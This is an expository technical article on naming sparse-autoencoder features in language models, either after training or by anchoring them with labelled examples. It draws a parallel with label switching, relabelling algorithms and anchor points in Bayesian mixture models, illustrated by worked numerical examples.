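# Anchoring sparse-autoencoder features with a few labelled examples, compared with naming them after training

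## What is a sparse-autoencoder feature, and what would it mean to name one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the internal signals of a larger one by combining a few features at a time, out of thousands or millions. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, whose internal signals are otherwise very hard to interpret. When features are named after training, nobody chooses in advance what each one will respond to. People or other language models examine the finished features and give them names such as "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge". The alternative is to tie a few features to labelled examples during training, so that their meanings are chosen beforehand. To judge which method gives more trustworthy names, we need to know what a feature is and what its name has to get right.

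### Activations and superposition

A language model turns input words into output words by computing long lists of numbers called activations, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. The model computes one list for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. A list of 512 numbers is a vector, an arrow in 512-dimensional space. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to read the list is neuron by neuron.

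Trying to understand a language model by interpreting its individual neurons mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer learns very little from knowing that this neuron is active. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

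A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third concept has to overlap with the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks that had to represent, for example, five inputs in two dimensions. Because of the overlap, a readout along one direction also picks up signal from neighbouring directions. But if each concept is rare, few are present at once, and a nonlinear readout can suppress most of this stray signal.

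Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two concepts whose directions are perpendicular, and so don't overlap, but sit at 45° to the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both concepts. Bricken and colleagues trained models with too little simultaneous activity for superposition to occur, and individual neurons were still polysemantic. In all these cases, the concepts may lie along readable directions even though individual neurons mix them. An SAE is a tool for finding such directions.

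### What an SAE computes

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a code with one number per feature, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $x$. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the encoder as

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

and the decoder as

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

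Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder's weights and bias for feature $i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When $f_i(x)$ is above zero, the feature "fires". The vector $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction, and $c$ is a constant offset. All the directions together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average, over many activation vectors, of

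$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty on activity, which pushes most of the code to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the SAE could lower the penalty while leaving the reconstruction unchanged, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match.

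Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty in favour of an older device called TopK:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W(x - c)), \qquad \text{loss} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 .$$

The rows of $W$ are the encoder weights. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher sets the number of active features directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to reach it.

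In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. A year later Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. SAEs are still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. It also notes that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret, many of them "boring".

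### A dictionary of three features

Shi and colleagues work through a case with three directions in a plane, 120° apart, which can serve as a small SAE. Suppose that feature 1 fires on French, feature 2 on legal language and feature 3 on computer code. The encoder weights equal the decoder directions, and the biases and the offset are zero. A French word has the activation vector $x = (2, 0)$.

| Feature | Direction | Encoder score | After ReLU |
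| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (French) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (legal) | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1 | 0 |
| 3 (code) | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1 | 0 |

The code is (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), a perfect reconstruction. The two scores of −1 are interference from overlapping directions, and the ReLU sets them to zero. TopK with $k = 1$ would give the same code.

With $\lambda = 0.2$ the loss is 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A code of 1.9 gives a slightly lower loss of 0.39, from a reconstruction error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.38. Gao and colleagues criticise the L1 penalty for this bias, because it shrinks every active feature towards zero. TopK avoids this bias because its loss has no such penalty.

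The miniature can also miss a concept that is present. For a word from a French contract, with two units of the French direction and one of the legal direction, $x$ is about (1.5, 0.87) and the encoder scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only the French feature fires, even though the vector includes the legal direction. If all three concepts are present in equal strength, their directions cancel to (0, 0). Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell this apart from an empty input.

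Now renumber the features, moving each one's encoder weights and decoder direction together:

| Order | Code for (2, 0) | Reconstruction | Loss at λ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, legal, code | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.4 |
| Code, French, legal | (0, 2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.4 |

Reordering the features changes nothing that training measures, because the reconstruction and the penalty are both sums over features, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The same is true of TopK, which selects entries only by size. Three features therefore have six equally good orders, and $n$ features have $n!$. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorts the features of a trained SAE by average squared activation, which leaves its reconstructions unchanged. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) treats two dictionaries as equivalent if their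 directions match after reordering and rescaling.

So a feature's number usually carries no meaning. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is number 31,164,353 of its dictionary, but it could have been any other. Some SAEs are ordered by design. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train SAEs whose early features must reconstruct the input as well as they can without the later ones, so different orders are no longer equally good. In their theory the most frequently active features come first, so a feature's position indicates roughly how common it is, but not what it is about.

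### Three things a name can claim

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, and an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence of a single concept. Naming a feature means pairing it with a concept, but calling feature 1 "the French feature" could mean three different things.

Calling a feature "French" could mean that French text activates it. This claim about inputs requires both specificity, meaning that the concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity, meaning that the feature fires when the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues measured both for a feature they called Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, a share that rises from 25% at the faintest activations to 98% at strong ones. The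 feature's sensitivity was less consistent. In a random sample, it missed five cases of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Sensitivity is harder to measure for abstract concepts, and Templeton and colleagues left the question largely open because they had no unbiased way to produce texts about a concept.

A name can fit its examples well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" scores highly on an automated test that mostly rewards covering the cases where the feature fires, but it wrongly predicts that the feature will fire on every other "stop" too.

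The name could also mean that the model itself represents the text as French at that point. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for such claims. The two most relevant here are that the activations must carry information about the property and that the system must use that information to do its task. Activations commonly carry information that the model doesn't use. Researchers often train a separate classifier, called a probe, to detect a property from a model's activations. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes can reliably recover a linguistic property even when the model cannot use it for its task. SAEs have the same weakness because they learn from activations alone. Bricken and colleagues warn that SAE features could in theory reflect structure in the data that is irrelevant to what the network does. Shi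 and colleagues cite a more worrying result from 2026, in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good description of a feature's inputs is therefore weak evidence that the feature is one of the model's own units.

Finally, the name could mean that changing the feature changes how French the output is. Evidence for this causal claim has to come from intervention. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. Templeton and colleagues raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. These results are strong, partly because the SAE never saw the model's outputs during training, but the features were hand-picked.

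The inputs that activate a feature don't always predict its effects. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) gives an example in which a stronger statistical link between a feature and a behaviour doesn't mean that editing the feature has a larger effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how a feature can steer attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text, without matching any recognisable word in the input or output. A feature's effects may also vary between contexts, so one striking demonstration isn't enough to justify a general name. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring how comparable a feature's effects are across contexts.

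A name is trustworthy if it predicts new cases of whichever claim it makes, rather than only fitting the examples that suggested it. If "French" is a claim about inputs, the feature should fire on French texts that were not used to choose the name, and not on Spanish ones. If it is a claim about effects, the name should predict what amplifying the feature does on a new prompt. A claim about representation is the hardest to test, because it needs evidence both that the information is there and that later computation uses it. Shi and colleagues use a finer division into six levels of claim, and their top level also requires an account of the features to predict behaviour that was not used to build the account.

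### Naming afterwards or anchoring beforehand

Post-hoc naming starts from a finished SAE. In the basic procedure Peng and colleagues describe, a language model compares texts on which a feature is strong with texts on which it is weak, and proposes a concept that the strong ones share. Anchoring instead starts with a concept and uses a labelled example, or a direction computed from labelled examples, as an anchor that someone ties to a chosen component or feature during fitting. Kunkel and Peruggia (2018), in *Anchored Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models*, assign a few observations to particular components of a statistical mixture before fitting it, because the components' numbers are otherwise arbitrary and a sampler can jump between equivalent numberings (label switching). Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*,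 apply a similar idea to SAEs. They average the activations of examples that share a label, scale the average to length one, and penalise a chosen feature by the squared distance of its encoder weights and decoder direction from that average. Suppose the labelled French examples in the miniature dictionary average out to the direction (1, 0), and someone ties position 1 to it. The order that starts with French has no penalty, while the order that starts with code has a penalty of 3 for the encoder plus 3 for the decoder, multiplied by the penalty's weight. The six orders no longer all score equally, and position 1 is now the place where the labeller asked for French. This doesn't establish whether the feature there fires on unseen French or whether the model uses it, so an anchored name has to pass the same tests as one attached after training.

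## Why are component labels arbitrary in a Bayesian mixture?

A mixture model describes data as coming from several groups when nobody has recorded which observation belongs to which group. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods and the Label Switching Problem* (Jasra, Holmes and Stephens, 2005) gives an early example. In 1894, Pearson fitted a mixture of two normal (bell-shaped) distributions to the ratio of forehead to body length in 1000 crabs. W. F. R. Weldon, who supplied the measurements, suspected that the crabs belonged to two new subspecies. The fitted mixture describes two groups of crabs, but either could be labelled group 1.

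### The model and its symmetry

A finite mixture has $k$ components. Component $j$ has a weight $\pi_j$, which is its share of the population, and parameters $\phi_j$, such as a mean and a variance. If $g(y; \phi_j)$ is the density of component $j$ and $\theta$ stands for all the weights and parameters together, the likelihood of $n$ independent observations is

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\, g(y_i; \phi_j).$$

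Each observation also has a hidden allocation $z_i$, the number of the component that produced it. For given parameters, Bayes' theorem yields the probability of each allocation:

$$P(z_i = j \mid y_i, \theta) = \frac{\pi_j\, g(y_i; \phi_j)}{\sum_l \pi_l\, g(y_i; \phi_l)}.$$

As with SAE features, renumbering the components only reorders a sum, so the likelihood stays the same.

A Bayesian analysis multiplies the likelihood by a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the parameters before seeing the data, and rescales the result to get the posterior. An exchangeable prior, which has the same density at $\theta$ and at every renumbering of $\theta$, is a natural choice when the analyst has no prior knowledge that distinguishes the groups. If neither the prior nor the likelihood depends on the numbering, the posterior doesn't either. Every region of high posterior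 probability then has up to $k!$ copies, where $k$ is the number of components, so up to 2 for two components and 720 for six.

All components therefore have the same marginal posterior distribution. Exchanging labels 1 and 2 turns the posterior for component 1's mean into the posterior for component 2's mean but leaves the posterior as a whole unchanged, so the two marginals must be identical. For the same reason, every observation belongs to each component with probability $1/k$. Kunkel and Peruggia show that under an exchangeable prior the posterior concentrates around the $k!$ renumberings of the true parameters, which remain equally probable however large the sample becomes.

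### Two distinct groups with the same posterior mean

As an example, we fit two normal components with equal weights and a known variance of 1 to the observations −1, 1, 9 and 11. Only the two means are unknown.

| Means (μ₁, μ₂) | Likelihood |
| --- | --- |
| (0, 10) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| (10, 0) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| (5, 5) | 6.6 × 10⁻²⁵ |

With a broad exchangeable prior centred on 5, half of the posterior probability lies around (0, 10) and half around (10, 0). The posterior means of μ₁ and μ₂ are therefore both ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. No observation is near 5, and the likelihood at (5, 5) is about 10²⁰ times lower than at either correct answer. Both posterior means equal the overall average of the data, but this match depends on the groups being the same size. If the weights were unknown and nine times as many observations lay near 0 as near 10, the data would average 1, but both posterior means would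 still be close to 5, because they average over the two numberings.

Jasra and colleagues found the same pattern in the crab data. Both component means had the same posterior mean, and each crab's probability of belonging to component 1 was close to ½. Yet the posterior for each mean had two clear peaks, one for each apparent subspecies, so it still contained the information about the groups.

Analysts can ignore the labels when the quantity they want doesn't depend on them, as *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (2015) points out. In the small example, both numberings predict new observations near 0 and near 10, so averaging over them leaves the prediction unchanged. Kunkel and Peruggia note that the symmetry does not hinder prediction. It does not hinder estimating the overall density either. The posterior also implies that −1 and 1 almost certainly belong to the same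 component, even though each has a probability of ½ of being in component 1.

### Label switching in practice

Analysts usually explore such a posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A sampler produces a long chain of parameter settings, called draws, each reached by a random step from the one before. In the long run, it visits regions in proportion to their posterior probability, so averages over the draws estimate posterior averages. In a mixture, a sampler that explores the whole posterior must sometimes switch labels. In the example above, μ₁ would stay near 0 for a while, then near 10, and its average would approach 5.

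A sampler can also avoid label switching by exploring badly. Jasra and colleagues simulated 100 observations from four well-separated components and ran the popular Gibbs sampler on them for 150,000 steps. It found all four means but stayed in one of the 24 possible numberings. A sampler designed to cross between distant regions reached 22 of the 24. The Gibbs averages looked more sensible, but Jasra and colleagues treat the lack of switching as a warning, because a sampler that misses regions known to exist may also miss ones that describe the data in a genuinely different way. The user's guide to Stan, a statistical programming language, warns that all known sampling methods become notoriously ineffective as the number of components, and with it the number of copies, grows.

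Celeux, Hurn and Robert (2000), in *Computational and Inferential Difficulties with Mixture Posterior Distributions*, conclude that posterior means cannot serve as estimates here, or under most asymmetric priors. They propose asking only questions whose answers don't depend on the numbering. To cluster the data, for instance, an analyst can assign one unit of loss to every pair of observations wrongly grouped or separated, and look for the clustering with the lowest expected loss. Jasra and colleagues regard this as the more satisfactory approach in Bayesian terms, because its conclusions depend only on the data and the stated prior. However, it often takes a lot of computation, and each new question needs a new loss and a new search. It also can't estimate the mean of "component 1", which someone studying a particular group may want.

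### Ordering constraints

A simple way to get such estimates is to require the means to increase, μ₁ < μ₂ < … < μₖ, which only one of the $k!$ numberings can satisfy. The analyst can apply this constraint after sampling, because Stephens (1997), in *Bayesian Methods for Mixtures of Normal Distributions*, proved that renumbering each draw to satisfy a constraint gives the same results as conditioning on it. Conditioning on the constraint is equivalent to using a new prior, equal to $k!$ times the old one where the constraint holds and zero elsewhere. This works perfectly in the four-observation example, because every draw near (10, 0) becomes a draw near (0, 10).

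Ordering the components by mean (μ₁ < μ₂) fails when the means don't distinguish the groups. If two groups have nearly the same centre but one is narrow and the other wide, the narrow component will have the smaller mean in some draws and the wide component in others, so label 1 is applied to both. Ordering by variance would work here, but it would fail for groups that differ only in their means.

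Jasra and colleagues demonstrate the problem by fitting six components to a standard data set, the velocities of 82 galaxies. They compared the ordered means with those from a relabelling algorithm, which they believe correctly isolated a single numbering. The means are in thousands of kilometres per second.

| Component | Mean with increasing order | Mean after relabelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.07 | 9.71 |
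| 2 | 16.46 | 19.01 |
| 3 | 19.90 | 19.88 |
| 4 | 22.21 | 22.71 |
| 5 | 25.62 | 22.86 |
| 6 | 34.84 | 32.92 |

Stephens's six-component fit to these galaxies suggests how this happens. One component had about 3% of the weight and a very large spread, so the data hardly determined its mean. Whenever that mean is the lowest in a draw, the ordering gives the component label 1 and raises every other component's label by one.

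When each observation has several measurements, there is no obvious order to impose on the components, and Jasra and colleagues call finding a suitable constraint in such problems almost impossible. Celeux, Hurn and Robert showed that the choice of constraint can strongly influence the results. They found this "disturbing" because analysts usually choose an exchangeable prior in order to assume little. Jasra and colleagues reply that this influence is expected, because different constraints correspond to different models. A constraint adopted for convenience is therefore still a substantive assumption.

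### Relabelling algorithms

A relabelling algorithm chooses a separate permutation for each draw, so that all the draws agree with one another as well as possible. It measures disagreement by a loss and looks for the permutations that minimise the total. The best-known version is one that Stephens developed in his thesis and published as an article in 2000. It compares draws by the allocation probabilities they imply:

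1. For each draw, compute a table of the probabilities $p_{ij}$ that observation $i$ belongs to component $j$.
2. Give every draw a starting numbering, such as the one the sampler produced.
3. Average the tables over all draws, using the current numberings, to get a reference table with entries $q_{ij}$.
4. For each draw, choose the permutation $\sigma$ of the components that brings its table closest to the reference, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

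$$\sum_i \sum_j p_{i\sigma(j)} \log \frac{p_{i\sigma(j)}}{q_{ij}}.$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no draw changes its numbering.

A miniature run has two components, two observations A and B, and three draws. The labels have switched in the third draw. In the first reference table, A belongs to component 1 with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

| Draw | A in component 1 | B in component 1 | Divergence as numbered | Divergence if swapped |
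| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.45 |

Only draw 3 does better with its labels swapped. After the swap, the averages become 0.87 for A and 0.13 for B, and another pass changes nothing. If the first two draws had been numbered the other way, the algorithm would have ended with 0.13 for A and 0.87 for B. Relabelling makes the numbering consistent across draws, but which group is number 1 is still arbitrary, and someone still has to examine the components and decide what they represent. Stephens considers this an advantage because it allows interpretations "to be discovered rather than imposed".

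The procedure always stops, because no pass can increase the total divergence and there are only finitely many permutations. It may stop at a solution that isn't the best, so Stephens suggests running it from several starting points. Step 4 doesn't require trying all $k!$ permutations, because it is an assignment problem (matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost), for which fast methods exist.

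On the crab data, Jasra and colleagues found that Stephens's algorithm made the allocation probabilities far more decisive, and that it had in effect put the two means in increasing order. Their other example shows that relabelling, though it can undo a switch of labels, can't separate groups that the model has failed to separate. The heights of 454 plants of two types overlap so much that a histogram gives little sign of two groups. Relabelling changed the estimated means from 13.824 and 13.819 to 13.747 and 13.897. It also raised the weight of component 1 from 0.519 to 0.804, although the original analysis of these plants in 1948 had put it at 0.566. Jasra and colleagues argue that the algorithm worked correctly and revealed a posterior in which one component is enough to explain the data.

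Storing all those tables takes a lot of memory. The current software needs a probability for every observation, component and draw (R Documentation, *Stephens' algorithm*). For 82 galaxies, six components and 20,000 draws, that is nearly ten million numbers. Zhu and Fan (2014), in *Relabelling Algorithms for Large Dataset Mixture Models*, report that many loss-based algorithms become too slow as data sets grow. Papastamoulis (2015), in *label.switching*, presents a software package with eight alternatives.

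### Does relabelled output come from a model?

Stephens himself raised the main objection to his method, which is that renumbering the draws is equivalent to imposing a constraint, and so makes a "quite substantial change" to the prior after the analyst has looked at the data. He offered two ways to justify this. On the "Revisionist Bayesian" view, the relabelled components prompt an expert to recognise real groups, and the new prior expresses knowledge that the expert had failed to state earlier. On the "Mode-hunter" view, relabelling is only a way to find and summarise one of the $k!$ equivalent regions. A Revisionist can therefore ask how probable it is that a certain galaxy came from the component centred near 10, but the question has no clear meaning for a Mode-hunter, because the component is defined only within the summary.

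Jasra and colleagues find the Revisionist view credible, but they complain that researchers underappreciate how much relabelling changes the model. They also point out that relabelling minimises one loss and then uses the same permutations to estimate everything, whereas a full decision-theoretic method would derive a separate loss for each quantity of interest. In their own work, they still prefer relabelling when they need many quantities that depend on the labels.

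Kunkel and Peruggia argue that relabelling algorithms make it hard to examine what the analyst has assumed, and they doubt whether the output can justify claims about individual components. Readers can see an ordering constraint and dispute it. A relabelling algorithm instead imposes whatever constraint its iterative search arrives at, and nobody can write that constraint concisely as part of a probability model.

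In reply, defenders of relabelling can point to *An artificial allocations based solution to the label switching problem*, in which Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos relabel the hidden allocations directly. With four observations and two components, for example, there are 16 allocations, which form eight pairs. The two allocations in each pair, such as (1, 1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1, 1), group the observations identically. The algorithm keeps whichever of the two agrees better with a chosen reference allocation. Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos prove that the relabelled parameters follow a proper probability distribution, and that averaging this distribution over all $k!$ renumberings of the components gives back the original posterior. This kind of relabelling therefore adds no assumption about which observations belong together. Kunkel and Peruggia accept this point, noting that the method keeps one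 labelling for every possible grouping.

The reply is correct, but a method can pass this test and still give misleading estimates for the components. Renumbering a draw never changes whether two observations share a component, so even the ordering constraint that distorted the galaxy means left every grouping exactly as probable as before. Papastamoulis and Iliopoulos themselves observe that different choices of which allocations to keep can lead to distributions with completely different shapes. This hardly matters when the groups are well separated, because nearly all the probability falls on one grouping and the only choice left is which group to call component 1. When the groups overlap, many groupings share the probability, and the algorithm has to make that choice for each of them. The estimates then depend on a rule that is not part of the stated model. With an anchored mixture, the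 analyst can write down the full model in advance, but the model rules out every grouping that puts together observations anchored to different components.

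## How do a few pre-assigned observations fix the labels of a mixture?

Neither the likelihood nor an exchangeable prior distinguishes the components, so even a small asymmetry in the prior can distinguish them. In *Difficulties in Drawing Inferences With Finite-Mixture Models*, Chung, Loken and Schafer (2004) proposed creating this asymmetry by assigning one observation to each component before the analysis. They tried this on a simple case, a sample of single measurements from a mixture of two exponential distributions. They reported that one observation per component may be enough to eliminate label switching.

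Kunkel and Peruggia developed the idea into a full model and worked out what it assumes, how firmly it fixes the labels, and which observations to pre-assign.

### The anchor model

Kunkel and Peruggia call the pre-assigned observations anchor points. In an ordinary mixture, observation $i$ has the hidden allocation $z_i = j$ with probability $\pi_j$, the weight of component $j$. The anchor model changes this rule for the anchors only:

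$$P(z_i = j) = \begin{cases} \pi_j & \text{if } i \text{ is not an anchor,} \\ 1 & \text{if } i \text{ is an anchor of component } j, \\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ is an anchor of another component.} \end{cases}$$

An observation $y_i$ pre-assigned to component $j$ contributes only $g(y_i; \phi_j)$ to the likelihood, while each observation that isn't pre-assigned contributes the weighted sum over all components.

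If we anchor −1 to component 1 and 11 to component 2 in the earlier example, with observations −1, 1, 9 and 11, only four of the 16 allocations remain: (1, 1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 2, 2), (1, 2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2, 2). No two of these describe the same grouping, because swapping the labels would put the anchored observations in different components. The posterior means of μ₁ and μ₂, which were both 5 under the exchangeable prior, are now close to 0 and 10. In general, $m$ anchors reduce the number of allocations from $k^n$ to $k^{n-m}$.

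The model also rules out four of the eight possible groupings, those that put −1 and 11 together, including the one with all four observations in a single group. Relabelling would have kept all eight. The loss doesn't matter here, but if two anchors might really belong together, the model assumes they don't, when the data could have helped to answer the question.

At least $k-1$ of the $k$ components need an anchor. If only one of three components has an anchor, the other two can still swap labels, so the same grouping can appear under two numberings. Anchoring a second component also fixes the label of the third. Kunkel and Peruggia prove that under this condition every permitted grouping has exactly one labelling, and each anchored component has a posterior distribution different from that of any other component.

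### Anchors as a prior

Anchoring looks like a change to the likelihood, but it is equivalent to a change in the prior. Write $x_j$ for the anchors of component $j$ and $p(\phi_j)$ for the original prior on its parameters. The anchors contribute the factor $g(x_j; \phi_j)$, and by Bayes' theorem

$$p(\phi_j)\, g(x_j; \phi_j) = C_j\, p(\phi_j \mid x_j),$$

where $C_j$ doesn't depend on the parameters. The anchor model therefore has the same posterior as an ordinary mixture of the $n-m$ remaining observations in which each anchored component has the prior $p(\phi_j \mid x_j)$. Components without anchors keep the original prior, and so do the weights, because an anchor carries no information about how common its group is.

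In the small example, suppose both means start with a normal prior centred on 5 with standard deviation 10. The anchor at −1 moves the centre of the prior for μ₁ to −0.94, and the anchor at 11 moves the centre for μ₂ to 10.94, each with a standard deviation of about 1. The observations 1 and 9 then move these centres to about 0.02 and 9.98.

This prior depends on the data, but the model doesn't count any observation twice, because the anchors enter through the prior and drop out of the likelihood. The data can still be used twice if an algorithm searches the whole data set for good anchors, since all the observations then influence the prior. Stephens's worry about relabelling, that it changes the prior after the analyst has looked at the data, therefore applies here to some extent. Unlike with relabelling, readers can see the whole assumption, which is a short list of observations and the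 components they belong to. Each list also defines a proper probability model, so analysts can in principle compare lists by how well the models fit.

### How firmly do the anchors fix the labels?

Anchors make the other labellings improbable but don't exclude them. In the four-observation example, the means could still be (10, 0). The anchor at −1 would then be an extremely improbable draw from a component centred on 10, but a normal density is never zero.

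Collecting more data doesn't help, because the unanchored observations fit every renumbering of the parameters equally well. Only the anchors can favour one. Using a result that Cooley and MacEachern published in 1999, Kunkel and Peruggia show that in large samples the posterior gathers around the $k!$ renumberings of the true parameters, as it does without anchors, but no longer in equal shares. Let labelling $q$ give component $j$ the true parameters $\phi^0_{q(j)}$. Its limiting probability is

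$$p_q = \frac{\prod_j g(x_j; \phi^0_{q(j)})}{\sum_h \prod_j g(x_j; \phi^0_{h(j)})},$$

where the products run over the anchored components and the sum runs over all $k!$ labellings. In words, a labelling's share depends on how probable it makes the anchors.

Kunkel and Peruggia call a model "α quasi-consistent" if the largest of these shares is α. With two components and no anchors, α is 0.5. Adding anchors can make α approach 1 but never reach it.

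Take two normal components with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and $m$ anchors each, and write $\bar{x}_j$ for the average of component $j$'s anchors. The ratio of the two shares is then

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \exp\left(\frac{m}{\sigma^2}(\mu_2 - \mu_1)(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1)\right).$$

Suppose the true means are −1 and +1, the variance is 1, and each component has one anchor. Anchors at −1.5 and 1.5 give a ratio of $e^{2 \times 3} = e^6$, about 403, so α is 403/404, about 0.998. Anchors at −0.1 and 0.1 give a ratio of only $e^{0.4}$, about 1.49, so α is about 0.60.

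| Anchor of component 1 | Anchor of component 2 | Probability that component 1 is the group at −1 | Probability that component 1 is the group at +1 | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

More anchors can make up for uninformative ones, but many are needed. It would take 15 anchors per component at −0.1 and 0.1 to match a single pair of anchors at −1.5 and 1.5.

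The third row swaps the anchors of the first and has the same α, but for the opposite labelling. So α measures how strongly the anchors favour one labelling, not whether they are correct. This matters a great deal if someone has already decided that component 1 is, say, the healthy patients, but not if the numbers 1 and 2 have no outside meaning, because then both rows describe the same two groups.

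The last row is less obvious, because its anchors could be labelled correctly. A member of the group at −1 can have the value 0.5, and a member of the group at +1 can have the value 0.3. The limiting posterior still favours the wrong labelling, and more unlabelled data will not reverse it. If someone who knows the true groups picks one member of each at random, the member of the lower group will have the higher value about 8% of the time. With five random members of each group, the lower group will have the higher average less than 0.1% of the time.

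In practice nobody knows the true parameters, so Kunkel and Peruggia calculate α from estimates of them. A high value then also depends on the mixture having found the right groups.

### Letting an algorithm choose the anchors

Kunkel and Peruggia assume that the analyst often knows little about the groups and has no labelled observations, so they offer two ways to select anchors from the unlabelled data.

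One method is to choose the anchors that leave the least doubt about the labelling, as measured by the entropy $-\sum_q p_q \log p_q$. The entropy is zero when one labelling has all the probability and largest when all labellings are equally probable. For two components that differ only in their means, the minimum-entropy anchors are the lowest observations for one component and the highest for the other. If the components have the same mean but different spreads, the best anchors are the observations nearest the mean for the narrow component and those farthest from it for the wide one.

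The method that Kunkel and Peruggia suggest as a default is called anchored EM. It modifies expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm that alternates between guessing the allocations and re-estimating the parameters. From a random starting point, it repeats three steps:

1. Use the current parameters to compute $r_{ij}$, the probability that observation $i$ belongs to component $j$.
2. Make the observations with the highest $r_{ij}$ the anchors of component $j$, and treat their allocations as certain.
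3. Re-estimate the parameters with these allocations.

The aim is to approximate the ordinary posterior near one of its $k!$ equivalent peaks while distorting it as little as possible. Assigning an observation to a component in advance incurs a penalty of $-\log r_{ij}$, where $r_{ij}$ is the probability that the observation belongs to that component. The penalty is 0.01 when this probability is 0.99 and 0.69 when it is 0.5. The algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution, so Kunkel and Peruggia run it from many starting points and keep the best result.

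With the four observations and starting means of 2 and 8, the algorithm anchors −1 to component 1 and 11 to component 2, then moves the means to about 0 and 10. Starting from 8 and 2, it anchors 11 to component 1 and −1 to component 2. To choose between such duplicates, Kunkel and Peruggia define component 1 as the one whose anchor comes earliest in the data file. Sorting the file differently could therefore change which group is component 1.

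### Results on galaxies and simulated groups

Kunkel and Peruggia first tested both methods on the galaxy velocities, using five components with one anchor each. For comparison, they fitted an exchangeable mixture and relabelled it with Stephens's algorithm and with a data-based algorithm by Rodriguez and Walker. The table gives the posterior mean of each component's mean, in thousands of kilometres per second, with its posterior standard deviation in brackets.

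| Method | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 | Component 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchored EM | 9.7 (0.3) | 17.3 (2.1) | 19.8 (0.3) | 23.0 (0.6) | 32.9 (1.0) |
| Minimum entropy | 9.7 (0.3) | 17.2 (1.9) | 20.0 (0.5) | 23.1 (0.7) | 33.0 (0.8) |
| Stephens's relabelling | 9.7 (0.3) | 20.1 (10.5) | 19.9 (3.8) | 22.4 (0.7) | 32.7 (2.8) |
| Data-based relabelling | 9.7 (0.3) | 18.8 (10.4) | 21.2 (3.6) | 22.5 (1.0) | 32.7 (2.6) |

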